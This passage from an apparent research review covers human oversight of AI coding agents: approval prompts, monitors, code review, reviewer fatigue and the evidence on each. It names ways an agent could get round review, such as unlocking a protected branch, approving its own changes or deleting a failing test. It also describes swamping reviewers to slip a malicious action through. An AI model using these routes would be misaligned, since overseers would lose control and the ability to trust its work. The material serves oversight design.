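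Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests (24.2%) with the ledger and 39 of 120 (32.5%) with the log. After adjusting for the type of task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. By the formula given earlier for planted tests, reliably detecting a difference between 32.5% and 24.2% would take about 456 unsafe requests per screen, nearly four times as many as this study had. The number would be higher if each person's decisions tend to be alike.

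It's also unclear why the ledger would help. If it works by connecting earlier steps to the request, it should help most with cumulative violations. But unsafe approvals fell by about 9 points for cumulative violations and 8 points for local ones, where there was nothing to connect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. These groups are small, but a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. Hossain and colleagues suggest trying a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

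The study doesn't test fatigue. Half of the requests were unsafe and a session lasted about 20 minutes, so participants had good reason to stay alert and little time to tire. The ledger could make fatigue worse if a harness used it for every request. At the median speeds in the study, 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 55 minutes with the ledger. The extra time might be worthwhile for sending files outside a company, but not for every shell command.

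#### When the ledger is wrong

Participants always saw correct statements about the consequences, but in practice the monitoring program has to identify those consequences itself. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violating requests, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate requests. When part of the event record was missing, it caught 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%.

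A mistaken statement could be worse than none, because it might reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have checked the log. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk but haven't yet tested whether people notice when the ledger is wrong.

The monitor can also block requests without asking anyone. For one of the two agents tested, this cut runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. In that test, the monitor blocked both the requests it classified as violations and those it couldn't classify. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the uncertain ones to a person with a note of what evidence is missing. Only eight of the 240 requests in the detection test were uncertain, so a reviewer would have time to look at them properly.

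### More confidence without better decisions

A clearer display can make people feel more confident without helping them catch more mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps as it works. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

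In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The agent's record included the estimate, but participants found it long and repetitive to read.

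The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price. However, each summary was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how hard the errors were to spot.

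In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record and compared it with the original display. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers (77.1%) correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers.

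Confidence changed more than accuracy. The table shows how confident participants were in their judgement, on a scale from 1 to 7, when they accepted an answer.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the original display, people had more doubts when they accepted a wrong answer, so asking for a second check whenever someone felt unsure might have caught some mistakes. With the new display, they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, so this result needs repeating. People who caught an error were faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

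The checklist may have raised confidence because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported as complete, even when the report was wrong. The ledger avoids this by using recorded events and leaving the verdict to the reviewer. People's stated confidence matched their results better with the ledger than with the log, but the score used to measure this also improves when people make more correct decisions.

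### Checks that miss the problem

Reviewers can also work hard but check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the required tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases.

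In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests. But only 35 cases included a targeted check whose results could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the results but didn't realise what they meant.

One task was to calculate what a member owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with this particular calculation. Running the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal the error.

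Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence as 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the screen could show which requirements nobody has tested, such as how the code handles refunds.

Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They seemed to choose better checks and were more likely to understand their results, though they didn't check more often. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but practice could also explain it.

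An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one where the tests had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. But if planted requests have a similarly brief effect, planting them occasionally would measure reviewers' attention but do little to maintain it.

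### Making reviewers think first

Another option, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. It is related to making people swipe over or retype part of a warning, but it targets their reasoning, not just where they look.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

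When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so cognitive forcing undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

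People tended to do better on the questions with wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system less. People may therefore switch off the designs that work best. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others on the full decision, though both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people used a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer their choices. They followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without help, 53.7% when a warning appeared at the time, and 63.0% when they also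 had to write a response to the warning. The last figure wasn't significantly different from either of the others, so writing a response showed no benefit, but the study was too small to tell whether it weakened the warning.

The type of question may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested 214 people on writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the "what if" exercise didn't seem to help and may have made things worse. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so their preferences aren't a reliable guide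 to which question works.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes showing reviewers similar questions when they approve high-stakes agent actions, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The paper doesn't test this approach. The writing experiment gives it some support, although reviewing a plan for an essay is very different from approving a file transfer.

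Asking reviewers why they approved a request won't help if they lack the relevant facts. A reviewer could truthfully answer that the auditor is an approved recipient and still approve sending the raw invoice rows. A more specific question, such as "What did the agent use to make this file?", would direct them to the missing information. The harness could compare their answer with the recorded events and hold the request if they didn't match.

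The question would have to appear rarely and change with the action, or answering it could become as routine as swiping across a warning. Mitchell and colleagues also warn against training agents on human approvals without checking the quality of those approvals. If tired reviewers accept confident, easy-to-skim summaries, training could teach agents to write more of them.

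## Required review before AI-written code is merged

Software teams get another chance to catch an agent's mistakes when the agent finishes a piece of code. The code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the team's shared version. Teams already have tools for requiring a colleague to review the changes before the merge.

### How a code host enforces review

GitHub and similar services that store a team's code, known as code hosts, can lock the shared version so that nobody changes it directly. GitHub calls this a protected branch. Every change then has to go through a pull request, and the host refuses to merge it until it meets conditions that an administrator has chosen. Four of them matter most for agents:

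- One or more people other than the author have to approve the change.
- If the change touches sensitive files, such as the login code, a named owner of those files has to approve it.
- The project's automated tests have to pass.
- An approval lapses if anyone adds new code after it.

The last condition works like tying a permission prompt to one exact command. Without it, an agent could get approval for 20 harmless lines and then add 200 more. GitHub leaves this condition off by default and lets administrators skip the conditions unless the team removes that exception.

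An agent can get around all of this if it has the wrong credentials. Many coding agents run under the developer's own login and inherit its rights. For the gate to hold, the agent must not have:

- administrator rights, which would let it unlock the branch
- a second account, or control of an automated process, that can approve pull requests
- the keys for releasing software, which would let it put code into use without merging it

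The agent should also need an owner's approval to change the tests or the list of owners. Otherwise it could get around a failing test by deleting it.

Giving the agent its own account with limited permissions solves most of these problems but can weaken independent review. GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests, but if the agent's account is the author, the developer who asked for the change may count as an independent reviewer even though nobody else has looked at it.

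### How a finished change differs from a command

A team can usually undo a bad change after merging it, as long as the software hasn't been released. After release, reverting the code may not undo its effects. For example, if the new version deleted customer records, going back to the old version won't restore them.

Reviewers of a finished change also have more information. They can read the whole change, see which tests passed, run the program and ask the author what the change is for. They don't have to answer within seconds, because the agent can work on something else in the meantime.

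A pull request can be thousands of lines long. Someone who reads 10 lines a minute would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to read 2,000 lines. Rejecting the change also means throwing away finished work, which makes it harder to say no. Stopping a wrong approach at the plan wastes less work, and users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its single actions.

Code review doesn't replace approval of commands, because an agent can delete a folder or leak a password while writing the code and still submit a flawless pull request.

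### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Some of the growth would have happened without AI, and He and colleagues estimate that using AI raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold.

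The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each one doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages leave out the growth in volume. If they apply to the same period as the 3.1-fold growth, then for every 100 earlier pull requests there were 310 later ones. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

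The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals were likely hasty, because reviewers had twice as many changes to get through and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. But a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, since a good change may need no comment.

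Reviewers didn't treat AI-written code more casually than other code. In a comparison of pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The loss of review seems to have come from the volume of work and the company's response to it, which included approving some changes automatically.

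Skipping human review also made the company look faster than it was. The slowest tenth of all pull requests took less time in early 2026 than at their 2025 peak, but the slowest tenth of those that received a written comment still took at least 73 hours, up from about 63 before the surge.

### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. This is almost useless for judging the quality of review, for the same reason that a high approval rate is of little use for judging permission prompts.

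Reverts, which undo an earlier merge, are better evidence because they come after the code is in use. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. If the company had started merging a lot of obviously broken code, reverts would probably have risen.

But the revert rate depends on the quality of the code as well as the review. Suppose 4% of changes used to have a serious defect and reviewers caught half of these, so 2% of changes were merged with a defect. If AI tools and better tests cut the share of changes with a defect to 2.5% and reviewers caught only a fifth of these, 2% would still be merged with a defect. The revert rate would stay flat while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 50% to 20%.

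Developers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes might be for new defects or old ones, and AI tools may be more likely to label their work as a fix.

He and colleagues tested this by checking what developers did in the week after their code was merged. Developers opened a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after another change, but they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier overall. The result is reassuring about defects that the developer finds quickly, but the test misses fixes by the developer's colleagues and security holes that nobody has discovered yet.

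The company is also unusual in that it has no limit on spending for AI tools and has many new projects. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out slower damage. To measure review itself, a company would have to plant known defects.

### Merges with no human reviewer

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests from agents had no human reviewer. The sample covers May 7 to June 5, 2026, and includes only public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars (GitHub bookmarks). The margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

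Amplifying counts only people other than the author as reviewers, and this definition matters more than the margin of error. When Claude Code works under a developer's own account, that developer is the author, so reading every line before merging doesn't count as a review. If an agent opens the pull request from its own account, the same reading by the same developer can count. This could explain much of the gap between agents, where the share with a human reviewer ranges from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The samples for each agent are also small, averaging 38.

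The 44.3% figure covers changes on which no second person left a review on GitHub. Some of them may have had no human reader at all, but the figure doesn't show how many.

Other studies report very different rates of merging without review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the median project, close to 0% of both agents' and people's pull requests merged without review.

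Both can be right, because one counts pull requests and the other counts projects. If nine projects each merge 10 changes and review them all, and a tenth merges 200 and reviews none, about 69% of the changes have no review, but the median project has no unreviewed changes. A few projects may account for most of the unreviewed code even if most projects are careful.

Projects that merge without review seem to choose which changes to skip. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, such projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but 25% of agents' bug fixes. It makes sense to skip review less often for bug fixes, but skipping it for tests is riskier than it looks, because a weakened test can let a later defect through.

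The largest of these datasets comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI and 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Changes with traceable AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to be reviewed by someone other than the author. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

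The review rate was lowest among those the study calls fleet operators, a term that suggests people running many agents at once. Their rate fell below 30%, or to 40% when the analysis followed the same set of active projects throughout. However, it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

That study also found fewer human comments per 1,000 lines of code and treated this as a sign of falling attention. Longer changes could produce the same result if reviewers write the same number of comments on each one. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from people, although they merged faster.

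*SWE-chat* (2026) records what users and agents did in almost 18,000 real coding sessions from more than 700 public projects. But it doesn't record whether the code was merged, as *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) points out, so it can't show how often AI-written code is merged without review.

### Amazon's reported senior sign-off

A company can also have its most experienced people review risky changes. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the report drew on internal emails about a March 10 meeting held after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site.

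Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. In a statement that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to March 11, the company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting.

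NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, later described a different rule. It said Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to record it in an approval tool. If the rule applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI to write them, Amazon could still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI.

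The same documents describe two of the outages:

- On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible.
- On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

Senior sign-off on AI-assisted work might have helped with the first outage, since an experienced engineer could have known that the wiki was out of date. It would not have helped with the second, far larger outage, which happened because someone could release a change without approval.

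Overly broad access also seems to have been the problem in a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, as relayed by GeekWire, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon disputes parts of that account and attributes the incident to misconfigured access controls. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

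Amazon hasn't published figures showing whether any of these measures reduced outages. Even if outages fell, it would be hard to attribute the drop to review, because Amazon was also adding automated safeguards and tightening its reliability tests.

A sign-off rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes has other weaknesses. It relies on engineers to declare that they used AI, and an engineer who acts on a chatbot's advice may not think of the result as AI-assisted. It also adds work for the people with the least time to spare. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* says that Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and that several engineers reported more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption.

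Sign-off can also shift blame to the reviewer without reducing the risk. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they could barely control. A senior engineer who must approve 50 changes a day could easily end up in that position.

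### Does a second reviewer help?

Two reviewers who each catch half of the defects will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same defects. The pair can do worse than one reviewer working alone if each relies on the other. For example, if each reviewer's catch rate drops from 50% to 25%, together they would catch about 44%, assuming their misses are still unrelated.

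Hospitals often require a similar review for medicines, in which a second nurse checks a dose before the first one gives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) describes an observation of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses almost always brought in a colleague, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose the first nurse had calculated.

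These required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to do a check that the policy didn't require. Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they thought were worthwhile, or those who chose to do extra checks may have been more careful in general.

An experiment gives more support to double-checking. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose, in a simulated emergency. Single nurses caught the wrong vial 54% of the time, while pairs always caught it. Single nurses caught the wrong dose 9% of the time and pairs 33%, so even pairs missed most of the dosing errors. The trial included only 43 pairs of nurses, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

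People may also try less hard when they share responsibility with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others saw boards that a robot had already checked. When the robot began to miss defects, the people working with it found an average of 3.3 of them, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, although both groups looked over about as much of each board. The study was small, but its setup resembles a code review in which an AI tool has already approved the pull request.

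Code hosts make independent review difficult because they show everyone the first reviewer's approval and comments. A team that wants two independent checks could hide the first review until the second reviewer has submitted theirs. Each reviewer should also start from what the change is supposed to do, not from the agent's summary or a colleague's. Similarly, the EU's AI Act generally requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it.

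Giving reviewers different jobs may help too. If one looks for security problems and the other tests whether the program does what the user asked, neither can assume the other has done their job. The person who asked the agent for the change is a poor choice for second reviewer, because they may share the misunderstanding that produced the defect.

### Limits on useless comments

Automated reviewers can also create alert fatigue. At the company that He et al. studied, review tools wrote about half of all comments on pull requests. If many of these comments are pointless, developers will learn to scroll past them.

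Google had a way to prevent this before AI reviewers were common. Its Tricorder system, which Sadowski and colleagues described in 2015, runs automated checks on each change and posts the results as review comments. Developers can click "Not useful" on any comment. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that Google switches off any check whose "not useful" rate goes above 10% until the check's author improves it.

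The limit counts a comment as a false alarm if developers don't find it worth acting on, even if it is technically correct. This makes whoever writes a check responsible when it wastes other people's time, whereas many hospitals keep alerts that doctors nearly always override. However, the clicks measure what developers think of a comment, and a developer in a hurry may reject a warning that would have prevented a serious fault.

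Google has since added comments written by a language model. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, which points out departures from the company's coding guidelines. Google applied the same principle here, using developers' feedback to suppress the kinds of comment they often rejected. It's unclear whether the 10% limit applies to these comments.

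The same limit would be too strict for rare dangers. Google's rule would require switching off the filter in the earlier example, because nearly all of its alerts were false alarms. A limit on useless comments works for common problems such as unclear names or missing error checks, because it leaves developers more time for the useful comments. For a fault that could expose customers' data, a team may have to accept many more false alarms.

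## How many escalations a reviewer can handle

Each action that a team escalates, or passes to a person, is another chance to catch a mistake, but it leaves less time and attention for the other requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that the approval gate uses up. A gate that escalates 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that escalates five if its reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit by the 300th request, because a malicious action is then more likely to get through.

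### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan built a guard that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. Actions below a chosen threshold run without a prompt, and the others go to a reviewer.

Turan tried the guard on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. One was a delete command disguised by encoding. Another looked alarming but only deleted a folder of packages that the developer could download again. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, so two-thirds counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

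Averaged over every possible threshold, about 37% of the actions that the guard let through were dangerous. With this mix of actions, random scores would give about 66% and perfect scores about 30%, so the guard ranked most actions reasonably well. But it scored at least one dangerous action so low that catching every dangerous action meant escalating almost everything.

The reviewer in the model is a formula. It catches every dangerous action among the first *C* requests, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

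*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards. The table shows what happened when Turan combined this formula with the guard's scores.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
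|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a model, not a study of human reviewers. Turan says that they follow from assuming reviewers tire in this way, and that the idea of a tiring reviewer comes from earlier work. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and using one capacity for every kind of request is a simplification. *RADAMS* (2021), an earlier model of security analysts, uses a threshold that varies with the analyst's expertise and the type of alert.

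The order of the requests also matters. In Turan's formula, a request can make the reviewer worse only at judging the requests that come after it. If the reviewer handled the riskiest requests first, adding less risky ones at the end would never reduce the number of dangerous requests caught. Harmless requests do damage when they arrive before dangerous ones, which is hard to avoid when an agent asks for approval as it works. A team could, however, collect the requests that can wait and sort them by risk.

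An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped every attack that came after fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 its reviewer was as worn out as the other guard's. The comparison assumes that both guards escalate the malicious action. An attacker who could disguise it well enough to get a low score would avoid review altogether.

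### Disagreement about what is risky

A count of dangerous actions depends on who decides what is dangerous. Turan measured disagreement by having a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a reviewer strict about compliance. No people took part, although the paper's summary calls the three roles "reviewers".

The three sets of labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures how often reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

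κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of labels that match, and *P*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.52 usually counts as moderate. If the labels were split in the same proportions as Turan's own, about 35% of pairs would match by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that about 69% matched overall.

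Most of the disagreement involved the pragmatic role, which labelled 87 actions as safe, while the cautious role labelled 45 as safe. People who work on the same project might agree more, because this gap partly reflects the roles, or less, because one model played all three roles with the same knowledge and blind spots.

Teams should expect some disagreement over borderline actions, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. They need a written standard for these cases before they can count the requests that reviewers wrongly approve. For planted tests, it makes sense to use requests that everyone on the team would refuse.

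### When a longer queue catches less

The general argument doesn't depend on Turan's formula. Suppose a filter ranks actions by risk and escalates the top *n*. If *D*(*n*) of these are dangerous and the reviewer catches a share *c*(*n*) of them, the expected number caught is *D*(*n*) × *c*(*n*). As *n* grows, each additional action escalated is less likely to be dangerous, because a good filter ranks most of the dangerous ones near the top. Escalating more actions lowers the expected number caught once *c* falls proportionally faster than *D* rises.

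The example below uses 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and two filters. The filters have the error rates that Anthropic measured for the first stage of auto mode's classifier and for both stages together. The reviewer's catch rates are those of Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts (5%) and early in a session (17%).

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
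| Dangerous actions missed by the filter | 6.6% | 17% |
| Requests sent to the reviewer | 867 | 57 |
| Dangerous requests among them | 18.7 (2.2%) | 16.6 (29%) |
| Assumed catch rate of the reviewer | 5% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The reviewer stops three times as many dangerous actions when working with the filter that misses more of them. If the rate is 17% for the first 50 requests in each queue and 5% for the rest, the totals change only slightly, to 1.1 and 2.6.

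These catch rates are illustrative, because the study they come from didn't compare filters of different precision, and the filter rates come from another study. Researchers still need to measure how a filter's precision affects reviewers' attention to agent prompts.

However, a smaller difference in attention is enough for the reviewer to catch more dangerous actions in the shorter queue. The longer queue contains only 12.5% more dangerous actions, so the reviewer catches fewer in total if their catch rate there is more than about 11% lower in relative terms. For example, a reviewer who catches 17% in the short queue would catch fewer in the long one if their rate fell below 15.1%.

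Even in the better result, more than 17 of the 20 dangerous actions go ahead. If the two-stage filter blocked everything it flagged, as auto mode normally does, instead of asking a person, it would stop 16.6 of the 20 and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. Asking a person is better than blocking automatically only if that person is good enough at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

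### Evidence from people with real queues

Turan assumes a much steeper decline than the best data on long queues show. In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (2021), Backmann, Larsen and colleagues analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. After adjusting for the time of day and other differences, they estimated that radiologists caught 88.6% of cancers at the tenth image after a break, 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th.

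That is a relative fall of 7% over almost 300 images. If people reviewing agents' actions declined this slowly, they could still catch more problems with a longer queue. The radiologists also wrongly flagged fewer healthy women as they went on. On the measures used earlier for rare targets, sensitivity barely changed between the 10th and 300th images (2.83 and 2.78), while the criterion rose from 0.21 to 0.46. The radiologists seem to have become more reluctant to report a cancer rather than less able to recognise one. But the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist who read the same images had spotted it, so it leaves out cancers both missed.

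*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. It included cancers that appeared within three years of screening. The experts' detection of cancer didn't fall significantly over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The study doesn't rule out a moderate decline in detection, because its margin of error, compounded over 200 cases, runs from a drop of about a fifth in the odds of detection to a slight rise.

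These radiologists had years of training and chose their own pace and breaks. A developer who wants to get back to work may tire of prompts much sooner. Even a reviewer who never tires is still limited by time. At 33 seconds per request, the typical time with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, 57 requests take about half an hour and 867 take eight hours.

Security operations centres are a closer comparison. Their analysts check alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, and nearly all are harmless. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. They define one sign of alert fatigue as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift. Turan's model assumes the same fall, but the evidence they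 cite for it is analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports, not measured catch rates. Most of the research they review tests software on stored data.

Two experiments with security alerts looked at false alarms directly. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers, many of them students, judged 50 alerts about suspicious logins. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. On average, people in the first group caught 78% of the real attacks and people in the second caught 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

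The second group took about 40% longer, the opposite of what would happen if false alarms made people click through. Its members also sent a higher proportion of false alarms to a senior analyst, mostly because of the mix of alerts, since both groups judged about three-quarters of them correctly. Everyone finished within an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of weeks of false alarms. It also didn't test precision close to the 2.2% of the first filter in the example. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a test by Sawyer and Hancock that came closer, in which 20%, 5% or 1% of emails were malicious. People did worse at detecting attacks at the 1% rate.

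The other experiment, *SAIBERSOC* (2020), gives more support to shorter queues. It inserted two attacks into recorded traffic at a university's security centre and asked 63 pairs of students to find them in 50 minutes. Half of the pairs, chosen at random, used a system without the 14% of detection rules that were irrelevant to the university. Removing these rules roughly tripled the odds of reporting an attack that raised a single alert, but made no clear difference for an attack that raised several.

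A single dangerous request in an agent's queue is more like the attack with one alert. But the students may have found that attack because they had less to get through in the time, rather than because they paid closer attention to each alert. They also knew there would be at least one attack. Taken with the small benefits from removing hospital alerts, this evidence suggests that cutting false alarms helps, though probably by less than the threefold difference in the worked example.

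### Severity and reversibility

A count of dangerous actions gives a lost scratch file the same weight as a deleted customer database. It is better to rank actions by the harm that a review is likely to prevent. This is the chance that the action is harmful, multiplied by the severity of the harm and by the chance that the reviewer catches the problem. The gate should require approval when this expected benefit outweighs the burden of interrupting the reviewer.

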